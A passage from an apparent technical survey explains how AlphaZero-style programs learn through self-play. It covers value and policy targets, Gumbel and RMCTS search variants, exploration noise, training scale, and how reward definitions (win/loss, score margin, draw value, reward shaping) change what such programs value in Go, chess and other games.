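The most extreme form of bootstrapping looks a single move ahead. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, tested this in September 2026. Their program has a value network but no policy network, and its training uses no tree search. In each position it evaluates every position one move away and takes the best of these, with the sign reversed, as the target:

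target for s = the largest value of −V(f(s, a)) over all legal moves a, using the true result where a move ends the game

It then plays the best-looking move most of the time and a random one otherwise (30% of the time in the smaller games).

In the queen endgame, this target is +1 immediately, however often the program would find the mate, because checkmate is a legal move and the rules determine its result. The target therefore estimates the value under perfect play, whereas AlphaZero's outcome target estimates the value under current play. If the program could update every position of a game exactly, the correct values would spread back one move per round and reach the starting position after as many rounds as the longest game has moves. The network only approximates this on the positions the program visits.

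There were good reasons to expect the method to fail. It combines a neural network, bootstrapping, and learning about one policy (the best moves) while following another (the best moves mixed with random ones). This combination is called the deadly triad because it can make estimates diverge. Taking the largest of many noisy estimates also tends to select ones that are too high.

Boige and colleagues compared the one-step method with their own AlphaZero implementation, using 32 to 512 simulations per move. They chose Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board, because perfect solvers exist for both. The two methods used the same network body and the same number of training examples. The one-step method did not diverge in any of its 20 runs per game, and its estimates were closer to the true values than AlphaZero's at every search budget.

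The learned values also led to good play. On a scale from −1 to +1, the one-step program, which looks one move ahead, averaged −0.09 per game in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex against AlphaZero with 512 simulations. The Hex score corresponds to winning 69% of games. The one-step program needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, compared with 512 for AlphaZero. Training for Connect Four took about two hours, compared with three hours to two days for AlphaZero depending on the number of simulations, although the runs used different machines. Using the one-step values in AlphaZero's search, with its priors unchanged, also reduced its errors against the solver.

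Part of the gain in accuracy comes from how accuracy was measured. Boige and colleagues measured error against perfect play, which their training target is meant to approximate and AlphaZero's is not. A network trained on game outcomes could correctly predict the results of its own games and still look inaccurate on this measure. The match results and the search experiment are better evidence because they test whether the values lead to better moves.

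Results on larger games were mixed. In Othello and 9×9 Go, Boige and colleagues tested the one-step program against the published AlphaZero agents from MiniZero, an independent implementation, using 200 simulations per move. The one-step program lost to these agents when it looked only one move ahead, but MiniZero became stronger when its search used the one-step program's values instead of its own. No experiment covered chess or full-size Go.

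Boige and colleagues suggest that alternating signs help keep the method stable. An estimate that is too high for one player becomes too low for the other one move earlier, so errors may partly cancel as they travel back. They did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, this stability may not carry over to single-agent tasks, where the sign does not change.

### Where results alone were not enough

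In July 2026, Kong and colleagues published a study of whether training on results leads to perfect play. They used Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the poisoned top-left corner loses. A solver can determine exactly which moves win.

On square Chomp boards, the program played perfectly in the games shown. A player can win there simply by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one and then mirroring the opponent. No such simple method exists for 9×10 and 10×11 boards, and standard AlphaZero made at least one mistake in all 60 games on each. It also made mistakes in all 60 Connect Four games, with the first coming on average within the first two moves.

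Kong and colleagues tried two remedies. The first gave the network the last three positions as input instead of only the current one. They tried this only in Chomp, where it didn't help. The second added a term to the loss that pulled the network's move probabilities towards the solver's best moves. The table shows how often each version chose one of the solver's best moves in full games.

| Game | Standard AlphaZero | Last three positions | Solver's moves in the loss |
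|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 61% | 48% | 95% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47% | 46% | 100% |
| Connect Four | 79% | not tested | 85% |

With the solver's help, the program played 34 of 60 games perfectly on the 9×10 Chomp board and all 60 on the 10×11 board. In Connect Four it still played none perfectly, though its first mistake came about four moves later. The perfect record on the larger Chomp board also depended on starting from the standard position. From 35 positions reached by random moves, the program chose a best move 83% of the time.

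The extra term trained the policy and left the value target unchanged. In Connect Four, the share of lost positions that the player to move went on to win rose from 14% to 17%. The improvement therefore doesn't show that better move labels correct the value estimates. The remedy also can't be used in chess, because nobody has a perfect solver for it.

These failures also occurred after very short training. The Chomp programs learned from 7,000 games and the Connect Four programs from 14,000, while AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million. Kong and colleagues did not vary the number of games or the length of the search, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the failures reflect a limit of learning from game results or too few results.

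## How search trains the policy and self-play supplies the games

The network learns its value estimate v from game results. It learns its other output, the prior probability of each legal move, from the search the program ran before choosing its move. Both kinds of training data come from games the program plays against itself.

### Copying the search

The second term of the loss, −π · log p, moves the network's priors p towards the search's visit shares π. The program multiplies each move's visit share by the logarithm of its prior, adds up the products and reverses the sign. This is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. For a fixed π, it is smallest when p equals π.

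In the earlier five-simulation search, moves A, B and C had priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search gave them visit shares of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The cross-entropy is 0.93, and its minimum is 0.67. The network gives each move a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to a move's score is p − π, the move's prior minus its visit share. A training step changes each score in proportion to this difference, lowering A's by 0.2 times the step size, raising B's by 0.3 times and lowering C's by 0.1 times. A step of size 1 would change the priors from 60%, 30% and 10% to about 50%, 41% and 9%.

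The game's result z does not appear in this term. If White plays B and loses, the step still raises B's probability by the same amount as if White had won. Reward reaches the policy only through the search's values, which come from the trained v or, where a search reaches the end of a game, from the true score. The search uses those values to choose which moves to visit, and the priors are trained to match each move's share of the visits.

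Because the two outputs share most of the network's weights, a step that corrects v also changes p slightly, but the change has no particular tendency to favour the moves the winner played. When Silver and colleagues compared designs for AlphaGo Zero, one network with two outputs predicted moves slightly less accurately than two separate networks, but it evaluated positions more accurately and made the program about 600 Elo points stronger.

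### How a policy gradient differs

The original AlphaGo improved its policy differently. After learning from human games, its policy network trained by policy gradient, which raises or lowers the probability of the actions taken in proportion to the reward that followed. The simplest such method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. For each move a that the program played, it changes the weights by

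Δθ = α × z × ∇ log p(a|s)

Here α is the step size, and ∇ log p(a|s) is the direction of change in the weights that raises the probability of move a. A win moves the weights in that direction, a loss moves them in the opposite direction, and a draw leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a position has two moves, X and Y, and the policy plays each half the time. The program wins 90% of games after X and 70% after Y, with no draws, so X has a Q of +0.8 and Y a Q of +0.4. Suppose also that a search would give X 80% of its visits. The table shows how X's score changes after one game if the step size is 0.1. Y's score changes by the opposite amount.

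| What happens in the game | How often | REINFORCE | Copying the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program plays X and wins | 45% | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| The program plays X and loses | 5% | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| The program plays Y and wins | 35% | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| The program plays Y and loses | 15% | +0.05 | +0.03 |

On average, REINFORCE correctly raises X's score by 0.01 per game, but each step is five times that size and 40% of the steps go the wrong way. Most of the wrong steps happen because Y won a game, although X was the better choice. Practical versions subtract an estimate of the position's value from z, so a win counts for less when the estimate was already high. This reduces the noise without changing the average step.

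Copying the search gives a steadier signal, but that signal is reliable only if the search is right. If the value estimates wrongly favoured Y, every step would move the policy towards Y, even after losses, until enough results had corrected v. REINFORCE doesn't depend on the search, because its average step follows the current policy's actual results.

AlphaZero's training is still related to policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE. Grill and colleagues point out that a policy gradient takes one small step towards the solution of an optimisation problem like the one that AlphaZero's search approximately solves. Both methods favour moves with a high Q, but REINFORCE has one noisy sample of Q, for the move it played, while AlphaZero's search estimates Q for every move it visits.

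### Policy iteration

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's training as an approximate form of policy iteration, a method that dates from around 1960. Policy iteration alternates between *policy evaluation*, which computes the values of the current policy, and *policy improvement*, which uses those values to choose better actions.

In the queen endgame from the first section, evaluating the mediocre policy shows that the mate has the highest Q. Improvement then puts all the probability on the mate, which raises the position's value from 0.74 to 1. The next evaluation passes this higher value back to the positions one move earlier, which raises White's Q for moves that lead to the endgame. If evaluation and improvement were exact for every position, both sides would play perfectly one move from the end of the game after the first round, two moves from the end after the second, and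 so on back to the opening.

AlphaZero approximates both steps. Its search is the improvement step, because the visit shares usually favour stronger moves than the priors do. Its finished games are the evaluation step. Both sides choose their moves by searching, so z is a sample of how well the program does with search, and v learns to predict how well a player that searches will do. Training then updates the network with the visit shares and game results, so the next games start from better priors and values.

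Earlier programs had parts of this loop. Guo and colleagues trained a network for Atari games on the output of a tree search, but the search never used the trained network, so training could not improve the search. In 2017, Anthony, Tian and Barber applied a loop much like AlphaZero's to the board game Hex.

### Why copying visit counts improves play

Policy iteration works only if the search improves on the priors. One reason to expect this is that, as Grill and colleagues found, the visit shares approximately maximise a score: the average Q minus a penalty for departing from the priors. The priors themselves incur no penalty, so their score is their average Q. The probabilities that maximise the score must do at least as well, and since the penalty is never negative, their average Q must be at least as high as that of the priors.

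In the five-simulation example, counting C as 0 because it has no visits, the average Q rises from −0.01 under the priors to 0.14 under the visit shares and 0.16 under the exact solution. These figures use the search's own estimates of Q, so the policy really improves only if those estimates are roughly right.

Grill and colleagues also calculated a limit on the gap between the visit shares and the exact solution. If the solution stays fixed during the search, the gap for any move is at most (K − 1)/(K + N), where K is the number of legal moves and N is the number of simulations. With 35 legal moves, this limit is about 4 percentage points for 800 simulations, but about 67 points for 16 simulations, which is too loose to be useful.

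Their experiments on the Atari game Ms Pacman fit this calculation. They used a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. With 5 simulations per move, most of the improvement over the standard algorithm came from training the network on the exact solution instead of the visit shares. With 50 simulations, that change made no noticeable difference. Most of the remaining gain came from using the exact solution inside the search, where positions deep in the tree still have few visits.

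### Guaranteeing improvement with few simulations

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple case in which a short search makes the policy worse. A position has three moves with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values of 0, 0 and 1. Sampling moves from the priors earns 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations tries the two most probable moves, both worth 0, and chooses one of them. AlphaZero's selection rule would also visit each of those moves once, so the training target would be 50%, 50% and 0%, and training would lower the probability of the only good move.

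The proposed remedy adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's prior. This makes the move with the highest total a random draw from the priors. The program searches the n moves with the highest totals, then adds to each of their totals a bonus that increases with the move's Q. It plays the move with the highest new total.

Without the bonus, the program would play a move drawn from the priors. The bonus can only make it switch to a move with a higher Q. For every set of random numbers, the final choice is therefore at least as good as the original draw, so the average result is too. With two simulations in the three-move example, the program tries the good move 49% of the time, and the average result rises from 0.2 to as much as 0.49, depending on the size of the bonus.

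With more simulations, the program searches in rounds. Given 200 simulations and 16 sampled moves, for example, it divides the simulations equally among four rounds and drops the worse half of the moves after each. It also changes the training target. In the standard algorithm, moves without visits have a target of 0%. The program instead uses an estimate of the position's overall value in place of their Q, so it treats them as average.

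Danihelka and colleagues trained versions of MuZero on 9×9 Go with between 2 and 200 simulations per move. Standard MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. With 400 simulations, the Gumbel versions only matched or slightly exceeded the standard ones in chess and full-size Go. AlphaZero's 800 simulations were therefore probably enough to make its visit counts a good training target in chess, though nobody had proved that they would be.

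The guarantee holds only if the search's action values are correct, and in practice most of them are averages of network estimates. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which extends the method to tasks such as controlling a robot's joints, states the same condition. A better rule for choosing among moves cannot make up for errors in the network's estimates of the positions they lead to.

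### Better targets or more games

Search takes most of the computation in training, so a program with fixed computing power can either search each move longer or play more games. In January 2026, *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* described RMCTS, a method for easing this trade-off. RMCTS divides the simulations in advance according to the priors, instead of choosing each path based on the previous ones, so a graphics processor can evaluate many positions at once. The program then works back from the leaves to the root, computing Grill and colleagues' exact solution at every position.

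RMCTS was weaker than the standard search with the same number of simulations. In 64 games of Othello with 256 simulations each, it lost by an average of 4 discs. With 512 simulations it won by an average of 7.2, and its games still took less than a tenth as long. In training on Othello, Connect Four and Dots and Boxes, it matched the quality of the standard method in about a third of the time.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, tested several other ways to reduce the amount of search in an AlphaZero-style chess program. Longer searches produced better moves. With the same network and opponent, raising the simulations from 200 to 1,600 per move raised the program's score from 32% to 75%. A 600-simulation search chose the same move as a 10,000-simulation search in only 72% of positions. The training target therefore still had room to improve at 600 simulations, which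 is close to the 800 AlphaZero used.

One experiment varied the amount of search by position. An extra network output predicted how much a longer search would change the result, and the program searched longer where the predicted change was larger. The targets became closer to those of a deep search, but the program was about 60 to 100 Elo points weaker than comparable programs with a fixed budget. Braun suggests that the easy positions had accurate targets because the network's policy already matched the search result. That fits the loss function, because a training step is proportional to p − π and is therefore zero when the target equals the prior.

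Braun also tried KataGo's mixture of quick and full searches, but it didn't transfer well to chess. With a quarter of the moves searched at 600 simulations and the rest at 150, the quick searches used 43% of the search effort but supplied no main policy targets. Extra value labels were also less useful than in Go, because chess games are shorter and their results are often clearer. Braun instead gave every move the same number of simulations and raised that number in stages as the network improved.

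### Exploration

If the program only ever searched the moves its network already liked, it could never learn that it had overlooked something. The noise that DeepMind added at the root of each training search changes the priors as follows:

P(s, a) = 0.75 × p(a) + 0.25 × η(a)

The values η(a) are random probabilities that add up to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. Smaller values of the distribution's parameter concentrate the noise on fewer moves. Silver and colleagues set this parameter to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of legal moves in a typical position. The weights 0.75 and 0.25 come from AlphaGo Zero, whose settings AlphaZero kept except where its designers reported a change.

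For a chess position with 35 legal moves, the noise adds 0.7 percentage points to a move's prior on average, which is roughly the threshold, worked out earlier, below which a move may get no visits in 800 simulations. But the noise is spread unevenly. In a typical sample, the move that receives the most noise gains about 5 points, and a move with a prior of practically zero passes the threshold in a little over a quarter of searches. That move then gets more simulations and a larger share of visits if its first evaluations are good, but few further visits if they are bad.

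Noise can also make a good policy worse, as Danihelka and colleagues note. Some of the visits it causes end up in the training target, so the network partly learns to copy the noise. Braun's program forces some visits to neglected moves at the root, then removes those visits from the target when the search did not otherwise favour the move.

During training, AlphaZero adds more variety by sampling moves in proportion to their visit counts. AlphaGo Zero did this only for the first 30 moves of each game and then played the most visited move.

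### What self-play supplies

If AlphaZero had learned by playing against Stockfish from the start, it would have lost almost every game. Nearly every position would have been labeled −1, the network would have learned to predict −1 everywhere, and the search would have had no way to tell good moves from bad ones. A beginner playing a copy of itself wins about as often as it loses, so the results contain information about which positions are better. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the program.

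AlphaGo Zero tested each new version of the network in 400 games against the best one so far. The new version took over generating the training games only if it won more than 55%. Between two equally strong players, chance alone typically moves the score over 400 games by 2.5 percentage points, so the threshold was twice that far above an even score. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest weights. A program that trains against itself could learn to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat older ones. Silver and colleagues reported no such forgetting in AlphaGo Zero, whose strength rose smoothly.

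Self-play also determines which positions the network learns from. Silver and colleagues published games from different stages of AlphaGo Zero's training. After three hours, it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. At 10 hours, it preferred a weak corner move that it later abandoned. After 19 hours, it showed a grasp of territory and influence. It understood ladders, long capturing sequences that human players learn early, only late in training. AlphaZero found the most common human chess openings without seeing any human games. In shogi, it often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other.

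Once the program stops choosing a line, later games contain few positions from it, and the network's predictions for such positions can become unreliable. The program's own games are still a better source of policy targets than human games. Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on games by strong human players, and it learned to predict 60% of their moves. It was better than AlphaGo Zero's network at predicting human moves and the results of professional games, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to copy a search that was stronger than the network itself, while the human-trained network learned only to copy the players.

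Braun's chess program shows what can happen when self-play training data leaves out some kinds of positions. To save computing time, an earlier version left the last part of long games out of its main training data and searched those moves only briefly. The network therefore had little practice at turning a winning position into checkmate. At the worst point, between 27% and 32% of games reached the maximum length without a result, and the program labelled their positions with the value from a short search. These unreliable labels made the network worse at finishing games, which produced more unfinished games. The program recovered after Braun restored the endgames and made several other changes, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

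The final version started half its games with up to eight random moves. It started most of the others from archived self-play positions, where it tried a plausible move that it had not played the first time. This resembles Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit.

### Scale and results

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for 700,000 steps on each game. Self-play ran on 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks, and network training ran on 16 newer TPUs. The table gives the results from their 2018 paper. The third column shows how long it took AlphaZero's rating, at one second per move, to pass that of the named program.

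| Game | Training time | Time to pass an earlier program | Result of the final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) | Won 91% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | 30 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero played its 44 million chess games in nine hours, or about 1,360 every second, using some 2.8 trillion simulations in all. The nine-hour figure therefore reflects how much hardware DeepMind used more than how quickly the method learns. The 2017 preprint also reports 24 million games for shogi and a 34-hour run of 21 million games for Go.

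AlphaZero scored 57.5% against Stockfish when draws count as half a win, a gap of only about 50 Elo points. Draws are so common in top-level chess that they shrink this gap, so the record of 155 wins to 6 losses is more informative. AlphaZero also clearly won matches that started from common human openings, and matches against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. In Go, it played the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, not the stronger one that trained for 40 days. AlphaGo Zero had the advantage of using the board's symmetry to generate eight times as much training data from each game.

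In 2026, Braun trained a chess program by self-play on a much smaller scale. Training took 2.5 days on one machine with eight consumer graphics cards, at a rental cost of $43.20, excluding development costs. The program played 3.25 million games, about a thirteenth of AlphaZero's total, and used an estimated 100 billion simulations, roughly one twenty-eighth of AlphaZero's. Braun's many changes to the method account for part of the reduction, but most of the experiments do not separate the effects of individual changes.

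Braun rated the finished program in matches against Stockfish 13, which searched a fixed number of positions per move. The program reached 1,658 Elo when it played its highest-prior move and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations. These ratings are not directly comparable with AlphaZero's. Further training added little, and the program stayed roughly 400 points below the top of the scale for Stockfish 13. Braun expects that closing the gap would require changes to the method, such as a larger network, longer searches in self-play or more new games for each training step.

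## How the definition of reward changes what is valued

AlphaZero's search and training work with whatever number the environment returns at the end of a game. If a programmer changes that number and nothing else, the same algorithm can rank the same moves in the opposite order. Go is a clear example because each game ends with a score. Each player counts the points they have occupied or surrounded, White adds a fixed bonus called komi (usually 7.5 points, to make up for Black moving first), and the higher total wins. AlphaGo Zero's reward did not depend on the winning margin.

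Suppose a player who is ahead late in the game has two moves to choose from.

| Move | What follows | Average win/loss reward | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Wins by 0.5 (95%) or loses by 10 (5%) | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.475 − 0.5 = −0.025 |
| Y | Wins by 20 (80%) or loses by 5 (20%) | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 16 − 1 = 15 |

A program rewarded for winning plays X, while one rewarded for points plays Y. Each move is correct under that program's reward. Compared with Y, X raises the chance of winning from 80% to 95% but gives up 15 points on average, and those points have no value to a program rewarded only for winning.

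### Giving up points and gambling

In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest margin possible. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes Hassabis as saying that the program maximises its probability of winning, not the size of the win. Okun, reporting from the same event, adds that professionals wondered whether AlphaGo could use a three-stone head start well, since its slow play when ahead might let the opponent catch up.

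A losing program does the reverse. Suppose one move loses by 2 points for certain, and another wins by 1 point 10% of the time and otherwise loses by 30. The average win/loss reward is −1 for the first move and −0.8 for the second, so a program rewarded for winning gambles on the second. The average margins are −2 and −26.9, so a program rewarded for points chooses the certain narrow loss. Most human players who want to win would gamble too.

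Some of the odd moves come from a lack of difference between the options, not from gambling. *One last rumination on dynamic komi*, a post on a computer Go mailing list, explains that every move wins when the program is far ahead and loses when it is far behind, so its choices start to look random. In AlphaZero's search, Q is then the same for every move, so the visit shares stay close to the priors. Training on those shares teaches the policy almost nothing about which winning move is better. Baudiš (2011) describes the problem as a low signal-to-noise ratio and notes that it often appears in games with a large handicap.

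In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf points to moves 87 and 161 of AlphaGo's one loss to Lee Sedol, threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost AlphaGo points or future chances. He attributes them to the way the search averages over simulations. In some simulations Lee ignored the threat, so it appeared to have a small chance of working. A program rewarded for points would at least have counted the points lost when the threat failed, but those points make no difference to a program rewarded only for winning when its predicted result is already a loss.

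Kierulf's own program, SmartGo, adjusts the komi internally until it has a good chance of winning, so that it plays for a reachable target. He thought this would not work well for AlphaGo, whose value network had learned only who was ahead, not by how much. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) proposed training a program to estimate its winning chances under a variable bonus, and tested this on a 7×7 board.

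### Training on the margin

With perfect play, a program that maximises its margin wins whenever a win is available, because any winning margin is larger than any losing one. The two rewards conflict in the example above only because the result is uncertain. It was therefore reasonable to ask whether a program could learn to win by learning to maximise its margin. Go programmers had long assumed, without published evidence, that it could not.

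In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) tested this by moving Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, to a 9×9 board and replacing the result z with the final margin divided by 81, the number of points on the board. They also removed resignation and the shortcuts that ended games early, since a program playing for points should keep going while points remain. They kept AlphaGo Zero's 400-game test for new networks, so they trained networks on points but still selected them by wins. They stopped after 1.4 million self-play games, when 40 rounds in a row had produced no better network.

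The program learned to play sensibly, but it lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, even though it was clearly ahead in several of them. It did not sacrifice a few stones for a better result elsewhere, and in balanced positions it tried to enlarge its lead so aggressively that it lost. It was about 1,500 Elo points weaker than SAI, a win/loss program trained on the same board for a comparable number of games, which corresponds to winning about one game in 5,600.

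This is good evidence that simply switching to margins makes a program win fewer games, but weaker evidence that margins cannot work, because it comes from one training run and one way of scaling the score. On that scale, the reward for a half-point win is only about 0.012 higher than for a half-point loss, compared with 2 higher under the ordinary reward. Pasqualini and colleagues chose the scale so that they could leave the search code mostly unchanged, but differences this small may have had too little effect on the search compared with its exploration bonus. They also compared the programs by games won, not by average margin, which their program was trained to maximise.

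### A blend of the two

KataGo not only predicts the score but also gives it a small place in what it tries to achieve, which Wu added to make the program more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps. For a final margin x, its search maximises the average of

u(x) = (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here b is the width of the board and c is the weight of the score, which was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 afterwards. The search sets x₀ to the margin that the network predicts for the current position. The arctangent flattens out away from x₀, so with c at 0.5 on a full-size board, the first 20 points above x₀ add 0.26 and the next 20 add only 0.10. The program therefore gains from picking up easy points but gains little from trying for an unlikely huge win.

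If the predicted margin is 10 points, this formula gives X a value of 0.75 and Y a value of 0.68, so KataGo would still play X. But if X's chance of winning fell below about 92%, KataGo would switch to Y, which wins only 80% of the time. A program rewarded only for winning or losing would keep choosing X until X's chance of winning fell to 80%.

KataGo's search computes this utility from the network's separate predictions of the winner and the score, so the weight on points is a setting of the search. *Minibal* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) goes further. It reuses evaluation functions that had learned to win through self-play, and changes only the rule for choosing among them, to create an opponent that gives people an even game. On its own turns, the first version of the search chose the move with the value closest to zero, but it lost far too often. The next version looked for the smallest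 value that was not a loss. Across seven board games, the best variant had average results close to even.

### An ordering instead of a number

With any blend, someone must decide how many points are worth a given risk of losing. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of AlphaZero meant to avoid that decision. It needs only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, such as "a fast win beats a slow win, which beats a draw". After each game, a player's reward is 2f − 1, where f is the share of recent training games that ended worse for that side. This reward shifts as the program improves, so the network predicts the outcome itself (win, draw or loss, and the number of moves left), and the program converts the prediction into a reward using the latest games.

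Schmidt and colleagues tested the ranking-based program on a small board of 3×9 squares with two chess kings, where a player wins by reaching the far side or capturing the other king. The program trained on the ordinary reward of +1, 0 and −1 did badly at first because it kept making moves that preserved the win but delayed it until the game hit its move limit. Even at the end of training, it did not resist as long as possible in lost positions. A hand-written reward for faster wins led quickly to perfect play, but Schmidt and colleagues also used that reward to score every program. The ranking-based program started slowly, since it had no past games to compare itself with and played at random, but it then learned to play well without anyone setting a weight.

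An ordering of outcomes does not settle a choice between gambles, though. Suppose a half-point win beats 50% of recent games, a 20-point win 90%, a 5-point loss 20% and a 10-point loss 10%. X then has an average f of 0.48 and Y of 0.76, so the program plays Y. If most recent games had been narrow defeats, so that a half-point win beat 85% of them and the other percentages were unchanged, X would average 0.81 and the program would play X. The program's recent results therefore determine how much weight it gives to the margin relative to the chance of winning.

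### What a draw is worth

Scoring a draw as 0 matches tournament chess, where a draw earns half a point. The value of a draw also determines how much risk the program accepts. If a draw is worth d, the program prefers a gamble with no chance of a draw to a certain draw whenever its probability of winning is above (1 + d)/2. At d = 0 that threshold is 50%, and at d = −0.5 it is 25%.

The opponent's draw must then be worth −d, so that the game stays zero-sum and the search can still get one player's value by flipping the sign of the other's. Some chess tie-breaks work this way. In an "Armageddon" game, a draw counts as a win for Black, so White should prefer any chance of winning, however small, to a draw.

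### Changing the rules of chess

DeepMind ran a larger version of this experiment with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, training a new copy of AlphaZero from scratch on each of nine chess variants with the same settings (Tomašev, Paquet et al., *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, 2020). Only one variant, "Stalemate=win", mainly changes the scoring, while the others change which moves are legal.

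In the queen endgame from the first section, the stalemating move would be worth +1, the same as checkmate, and the position's value under the mediocre policy would rise from 0.74 to 0.94. The trained program treated the two endings as equal. In this variant, 37.2% of decisive games ended in stalemate, and Tomašev and colleagues note that AlphaZero often stalemated its opponent when it could have given mate instead.

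"Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero" estimates what the pieces are worth with a simple formula that predicts the result of a game only from the difference between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The formula was fitted to 10,000 fast games per variant, and the table sets a pawn at 1. In "Torpedo" chess, pawns can move two squares at any time. In "Pawn-sideways" chess, they can step to the side in addition to their normal moves.

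| Variant | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate=win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The values in the classical row are close to those in chess books, although nobody gave AlphaZero any piece values. The largest changes come from making pawns more mobile, which lowers the value of every other piece measured in pawns. The rook's drop under Stalemate=win fits the change in reward, since many endings with an extra pawn are draws in classical chess only because of stalemate. But the drop is small given how rough the method is, and human estimates of a rook's value already range from 4.5 to 5.5.

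Changing the rules also changed how AlphaZero played. In classical chess, it strongly prefers the Berlin Defence, a solid reply to White's king's pawn opening. The main line of that defence depends on castling, so it disappears when castling is removed. Kramnik found that games without castling left both kings exposed, and he called some of the patterns in Pawn-sideways chess "alien". He judged that making stalemate a win had only a minor effect, mostly in endgames.

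Tomašev and colleagues also noticed that, in a variant where players may capture their own pieces, AlphaZero occasionally took its own queen, mostly in positions it was already winning. Its reward did not depend on how quickly it won, so nothing in the reward penalized these captures.

### Reward shaping

Game results are sparse, so designers are often tempted to add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping. The risk is that the program learns to collect the extra rewards at the expense of the result. One form of shaping avoids this. The designer picks a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every position, and adds to each move's reward the term

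F = γΦ(next position) − Φ(current position)

where γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in AlphaZero. Boeckx and Neyt (2026), in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, credit the proof that this leaves the best strategies unchanged to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell.

For a game with positions s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the proof is short. Measure Φ from White's side throughout and add up all the terms:

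[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. If Φ is 0 for every finished game, White's total reward is z − Φ(s₀), where z is the result for White. The starting position is the same whatever the players do, so every strategy's reward shifts by the same amount. By the same reasoning, every move's Q at any later position s shifts by −Φ(s), so the ranking of the moves there doesn't change.

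Suppose the potential Φ is 0.1 for each point of material White is ahead. White wins a knight (+0.3), loses its queen (−0.9) and then gives checkmate. The checkmate returns the potential from −0.6 to 0, which earns White another +0.6. The extra rewards sum to 0, so White's total reward is the +1 for winning.

A plain bonus for captures is not cancelled at the end of the game. Suppose material is level and White can take Black's queen, but doing so stalemates Black. White can also play a quiet attacking move that leads to no captures, wins 80% of the time and otherwise draws. By results alone, the capture is worth 0 and the attack 0.8. A bonus of 0.1 per point of captured material makes the capture worth 0.9, so the program takes the queen and draws. With the potential, the capture earns nothing extra, because Φ is 0 both when material is level and when the game is over.

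Deducting the same amount for each piece White loses would not fix the bonus. The rewards during the game would then match those from the potential, except at pawn promotions, but White would still keep the net bonus when the game ended. The program would therefore be playing for the result plus its final lead in material.

### Does shaping help?

The proof concerns the ranking of strategies, not how quickly a program finds a good one or where a limited training run ends up. Boeckx and Neyt tested shaping in AlphaZero on Othello, with a potential built from seven standard ideas about the game, such as holding corners and having many legal moves. They compared four versions:

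- standard AlphaZero;
- a search that added 0.15 × (Φ of the leaf − Φ of its parent) to each leaf's value;
- a network with an extra output trained to predict Φ, with a weight that fell from 1.0 to 0.1 over 20 rounds of training;
- both changes together.

The value targets were still the game results, and all shaping was off during testing. Boeckx and Neyt measured how many rounds of training each version needed to win 75% of its games against level 30 of Edax, a strong Othello program. The shaped search alone did slightly worse than standard AlphaZero. The extra output helped a little, but not every time. Only the combination consistently learned faster than standard AlphaZero, and its advantage shrank as the number of simulations rose. Boeckx and Neyt suggest that a deeper search finds good strategies without guidance, and call the work an initial assessment.

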